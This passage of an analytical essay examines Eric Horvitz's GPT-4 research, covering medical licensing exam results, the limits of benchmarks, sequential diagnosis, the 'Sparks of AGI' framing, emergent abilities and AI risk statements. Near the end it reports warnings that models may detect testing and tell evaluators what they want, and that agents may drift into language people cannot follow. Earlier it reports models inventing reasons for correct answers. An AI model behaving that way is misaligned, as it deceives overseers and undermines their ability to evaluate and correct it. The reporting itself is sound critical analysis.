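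To deal with contamination, the researchers built a test from Japan's national medical licensing exam of February 2024, held after o1-preview's training data cutoff. They left out questions with images or several correct answers, leaving 275, and kept the text in Japanese. The reported score was 98.2%, and the pass mark is usually around 80%. This score too seems to come from a vote over 15 answers, this time with a more detailed prompt. The plain prompt averaged 95.6%.

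This is the best evidence in the series that a model can get a high score without having seen the test, although older Japanese exams with similar questions may have been in the training data. It is weak evidence about GPT-4 in 2023, because the researchers report no score on this exam for the original model. They also ignored the exam's rule that a candidate who picks four or more "forbidden" options fails, whatever the total score. A count of right answers doesn't distinguish ordinary mistakes from those the examiners consider unacceptable.

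Solved examples had helped GPT-4, but they often lowered o1-preview's scores, even though the newer model did better overall. On MedQA, five random examples lowered its score by 1.4 points and five examples similar to the question lowered it by 2.2, though both kinds helped slightly on the Japanese exam. The researchers suggest that the examples may have confused the model.

The other exception was Step 3 of the USMLE self-assessment, where o1-preview scored 80.7% and the original GPT-4 had scored 81.3%, a difference of one answer out of 176. On Steps 1 and 2 of the same material, o1-preview was about nine points ahead. Step 3 is meant to test whether a doctor is ready to practice without supervision, so the lack of progress there matters. But o1-preview did improve on the Step 3 sample test, from 89.8% to 96.4%, and the paper doesn't explain why the two Step 3 results differ.

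### From exam scores to clinical skill

The main objection to all three studies is that answering exam questions is not the same as treating patients. The authors acknowledged this each time. In March 2023 they wrote of a "large gap" between doing well on exams and successful clinical use, and in the Medprompt paper they noted that such tests are designed to measure human competence. Exam writers have also already done much of a doctor's work by deciding which facts matter and including the right answer among the choices.

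Horvitz later helped test how serious this problem is. He co-authored *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study that tried to find out why newer models do so well on medical questions with images. The researchers chose 175 questions from the New England Journal of Medicine that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture, then removed the picture. Random guessing would give 20%. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images and 66.3% with them.

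They then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make a question easier, and it did when GPT-5 could see the image. Without the image, its score fell to 20%. That suggests it had been relying on familiar combinations of questions and options, which it may have memorized or learned as patterns from the training data.

The result casts some doubt on GPT-4's 70% to 80% on USMLE questions with missing images, but it is not conclusive, because Gu and colleagues picked questions that gave no clues in the text, while the heartburn case gave plenty. On another set, from the medical journal JAMA, GPT-5 lost less than four points without the images, and the researchers concluded that many of those questions could be answered from the text alone. The USMLE questions probably included some that could be answered this way and some that could not.

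The study also found that models gave correct answers with invented reasons, such as describing features of an image they had not received. Medprompt's filter keeps any chain of thought that ends in the right answer, so it would miss this kind of error, and its developers knew of the risk.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) reports a different weakness, found by testing how four leading models handled contradictions in 40 medical cases. In five of the cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment while the other three models kept theirs. All four did equally well at recognizing which problems were urgent, even when the text was changed.

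Horvitz is the last author of *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a more ambitious attempt to get beyond multiple choice. The study turned 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into interactive exercises. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions and order tests before naming a disease. One language model has the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the file lacks a test result, that model makes up a plausible one. Another model grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the cost of the tests.

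OpenAI's o3 model got 78.6% of the cases right, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. Microsoft then had o3 play a panel of five doctors, including one who challenged the leading diagnosis and one who watched the cost. This system got about 80% right at $2,400 per case, or 85.5% at $7,184. Twenty-one American and British doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, averaged 20% on the 56 newest cases, at $2,963 per case, and the best of them got 41%.

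This is much better evidence of diagnostic skill than an exam score, because the system has to work out what to ask. The AI systems did at least as well on the 56 newest cases as on the older ones, and most of those 56 were published after the models' training data ended. The comparison with doctors is less convincing. All 21 doctors were generalists, who would often refer cases like these to a specialist, and the journal had selected the cases for their difficulty. The researchers also barred the doctors from using search engines, so that they couldn't find the published answers, and from using other outside sources of medical information.

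The exercise also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who had none. In an ordinary clinic, where most complaints are minor, such false diagnoses could matter more than solving a rare case. The researchers say their results do not yet establish that the system works in real clinical care.

No doctor or patient used a model's advice to make a decision about care in any of these five studies with Horvitz. Accuracy alone isn't enough to predict how such advice would affect care, since a doctor might accept the model's wrong answers or dismiss its right ones. Nori and colleagues warned in the Medprompt paper that better prompting could make the remaining false statements harder to spot. In its post on o1-preview, Microsoft called studies in realistic clinical settings "essential" and acknowledged that clinical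 trials are much harder to run than tests on exam questions.

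## What Horvitz and his co-authors said the results meant

Horvitz described his impressions of GPT-4 in late May 2023, in the essay for Microsoft that introduced the AI Anthology. He wrote that he was "awestruck" by the model and had noticed "unexpected glimmers of intelligence" beyond anything in earlier AI systems. He called GPT-4 a polymath because it could combine ideas from fields that people usually keep apart. The improvement over GPT-3.5 felt to him like a "phase transition", a physics term for a sudden change of state, such as water freezing.

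He expected GPT-4's successors to make further jumps, and he compared the possible effects to those of the printing press, the steam engine and electricity. He also had worries, and asked what would happen to jobs, how creators would get credit for work that AI learned from, and what malicious people might do with the technology. He wondered how people would see themselves once they were no longer the unrivaled source of ideas and art. He did not estimate how likely or serious any of these harms were.

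A month earlier Horvitz had been more guarded about where the technology was heading. In a Fortune interview, *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts*, Mathews (2023) asked him whether language models were laying the groundwork for AGI, and he said he was uncertain. He explained that a scientist who sees a spark will follow it, but that sparks from a flint do not always lead to anything more sustained. He also called GPT-4 "fabulously brilliant and embarrassingly stupid", since it could prove in verse that there are infinitely many primes but fail at multiplication. He took this unevenness to mean that it was not really human-like.

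### The AI Anthology

Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, recalls that the behavior of early GPT-4 convinced him to seek permission to share the secret model with experts in many fields. He says his team began studying it in August 2022, slightly earlier than the "fall" he gave in his 2023 essay. OpenAI supported the project, and twenty unpaid volunteers received confidential access.

The contributors listed by Microsoft (2023) include the mathematician Terence Tao, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Ada Palmer and Robert Wachter, who chaired the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. Horvitz gave them his case studies in education, science and medicine and asked them how GPT-4 and its successors might contribute to human flourishing, and how society could best guide the technology to benefit humanity most. Microsoft planned to publish four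 essays a week until June 26.

Both questions presuppose that the technology can do a lot of good. A contributor who thought that OpenAI should delay the release, or that GPT-4 was much less capable than it looked, would have had to go beyond the questions to say so. The contributors also started from examples that Horvitz had chosen. The Anthology was a sensible way to collect ideas about GPT-4's consequences from people outside the two companies, but it wasn't an independent test of the model.

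### Doctors and the "grand bargain"

At the end of the first medical study, Nori and colleagues, who included Horvitz, worried that doctors would rely on GPT-4 too much. It writes fluently and mixes false statements with true ones, so its errors can be hard to notice. They wanted doctors to hold themselves to the highest standards when checking its output. They also hoped that it would take over paperwork and leave doctors more time for patients. These aims conflict to some extent, because careful checking takes time, and the doctors with the least time are probably the most likely to skip it.

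They also worried about bias. Patients from marginalized groups already receive worse care, and the authors expected the text that language models learn from to be full of biases about race, gender and social background. They acknowledged that researchers poorly understood how this would affect a model's medical advice. Their own results could not show this, because they did not break the exam scores down by type of patient.

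Nori and colleagues' broadest point was that AI could upset the "grand bargain" between professions and society, in medicine and also in law, banking, engineering and accounting. The term comes from Daniel and Richard Susskind, who study the future of the professions. Under this bargain, members of a profession spend years in training, and in return society gives them prestige, above-average pay and the exclusive right to do their work. Nori and colleagues cited a study in which medical students were less likely to choose radiology because they expected AI to play a growing part in it.

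This makes Horvitz's question about how people will see themselves more concrete. Professions justify their privileges partly through exams, so a machine that does well on them could damage a profession's standing even if it cannot treat patients. The students' reaction to AI in radiology suggests that beliefs about what machines will do can change careers before the machines do it.

### Was it a phase transition?

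Horvitz said only that the change *felt* like a phase transition. Taken literally, the comparison would mean that abilities appear suddenly once a model reaches a certain size. Researchers call these emergent abilities and disagree about how many are real.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that some of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts as correct only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the whole task with probability *p*¹⁰.

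| Accuracy on each step | Accuracy on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by only 15 points, but its score on the whole task increases more than fivefold. Someone who saw only the final scores might think the model had suddenly learned to do the task. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how close they were to the right number, the improvement with model size looked much smoother.

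This could explain part of what impressed the early testers. A long proof or computer program often fails because of one mistake, so a model that makes somewhat fewer mistakes can seem like a different kind of machine.

The argument fits the medical exams less well. GPT-4 answered with a single letter, so there were no written steps in which errors could build up, yet it scored far above GPT-3.5. The questions may have involved hidden steps, though, such as recognizing a disease and then recalling which drug treats it.

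Scoring by letter can also hide gradual progress. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 0.45 to 0.55 while that of the only serious rival falls from 0.55 to 0.45, its score on that question jumps from 0 to 1. For this reason, Schaeffer and colleagues included multiple-choice grading among the methods that can create false jumps. Across many questions of varying difficulty, though, these jumps would probably happen at different points, which would partly smooth the overall score.

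Two models are not enough to settle the question, because a straight line, a steep curve and a sudden jump can all pass through the same two points. Telling them apart would take a series of similarly trained models of intermediate size. Horvitz went from one finished product to the next without seeing such a series. OpenAI had also kept GPT-4's size secret, so outsiders could not tell how much the two models differed in size.

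Nori and colleagues took the "leap" from GPT-3.5 as a sign that scale brings large gains, and they expected bigger models to keep improving. But their experiments could not separate the effect of size from that of better training data or methods. They later used Medprompt to raise GPT-4's scores, which showed that scores could improve without a bigger model.

There is evidence for both smooth and sudden growth in ability. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, which suggests that this ability grew fairly smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below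 a threshold, and then their performance rose. This happened even with scoring that registers small improvements, so scoring cannot explain every jump.

"Phase transition" therefore fairly describes how GPT-4 seemed to someone who had been using GPT-3.5, but it remains unproven that the model's abilities developed that way.

### Choosing the word "sparks"

Bubeck and Lee told the New York Times that they had been unsure how to describe what GPT-4 did. According to the Khaleej Times, they picked "Sparks of AGI" hoping it would excite their fellow scientists. That is a legitimate aim for a title, but it means they chose the paper's most famous words partly for effect. The words also reached people who would never read the paper's caveats. In May 2023, Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* described the paper as claiming that GPT-4 had climbed several rungs higher than anyone thought.

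Microsoft was more careful, promoting the finding without making AGI its goal. A spokesperson told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that the company was "not focused on trying to achieve AGI" and wanted to help people with their work rather than replace them. Griffin (2023), in *New Microsoft paper claims GPT-4 shows “Sparks of AGI”*, reproduces this statement and another, in which a Microsoft spokesperson credited the researchers with observing "fundamental leaps" in GPT-4's abilities that signaled a paradigm shift in computer science. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was lowering expectations at the time, and described GPT-4 as "still flawed, still limited".

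Microsoft may have had a legal reason for its wording. In November 2025 the company announced a team to work on what it called "humanist superintelligence", and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that a contract had previously barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI. If that restriction already applied in March 2023, the spokesperson's statement is weak evidence of what Microsoft would have chosen to do without it.

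### The pause and the risk of extinction

The same month, more than 20,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more powerful models. Horvitz told Mathews that he respected the signatories and found their concern reasonable. But he called the request "very ill-defined", doubted that a pause was feasible and thought six months too short to mean much. He preferred more research, possibly even at a faster pace, along with some regulation. Capelouto (2023) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, similarly said he would rather see government move faster.

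The organizers were fairly specific in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where they explained that they wanted to stop only the training of models larger than GPT-4, not all AI research. Researchers could have spent the six months studying existing models, which is much of what Horvitz wanted. His charge of vagueness was still partly fair, because OpenAI kept GPT-4's size secret and outsiders could not tell which models were larger.

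In the same interview, Horvitz said he was "least concerned" about AI taking over and leaving people unable to escape its control. He was most worried about people using it for disinformation, manipulation and impersonation. Yet he signed a one-sentence statement that the nonprofit Center for AI Safety released on May 30 (IT Brew, *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction*, 2023). It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *Statement on AI Risk* lists him among the AI scientists, with his Microsoft title.

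The two positions are compatible. The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction or how likely that is, so someone who mainly fears misuse could sign it with, for example, engineered diseases in mind. Horvitz named biosecurity among the recognized risks of AI in his 2024 essay, and he published a post about it on Microsoft's blog in June 2026. He may also have become more worried during that month in 2023. Either way, his signature does not show that he had come to expect machines to take control.

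### The narrowing window

Horvitz had told Mathews that nobody fully understood what was happening inside these models. In 2024 he wrote that their capabilities were emerging faster than researchers could understand the principles behind them. He contrasted the models with the systems of his early career, which used probability and decision theory and which people could follow. Researchers now had to study neural networks from the outside, much as they study nervous systems. He hoped that the next decade would connect the two kinds of work.

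In a February 2026 talk, Horvitz also discussed who would be responsible for safety, according to The Stanford Daily's *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026). He compared AI developers to electric power companies, which cannot guarantee that every use of their product is safe. He said medical models trained at one hospital often fail at another, so hospitals need to test them on their own patients. He argued that society would not accept safety problems "at the edges", however much average performance improved, which is a stricter standard than the average exam scores in his earlier studies.

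In June 2026 Horvitz and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in the journal Science that people's opportunity to understand AI is shrinking. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarizes their reasons. AI systems now help design other AI systems, which can make the results harder for people to follow. AI agents that communicate with each other may gradually stop using language people understand. Systems people use every day may build up detailed knowledge of their users, including their fears and need to belong.

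Horvitz and West also warned that a model may detect that it is being tested and give the answers its evaluators seem to want. This would make informal questioning, the main method of the Sparks paper, less reliable with newer models. They recommended adding tests closer to real use. They also wanted explanations that people can check from AI systems that help build other systems.

Most of this extends what Horvitz said in 2023. He already thought then that people understood the models poorly, and in 2026 he still called for more research, but with more urgency. He had earlier treated the problem as one that scientists could work on as the technology advanced, and he now thought the chance to solve it might pass. He had also moved closer to a fear he once ranked last. He and West worried that people might gradually "lose interest in understanding and guiding AI", which could leave them with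 little say over it, though the two did not predict that machines would seize control.
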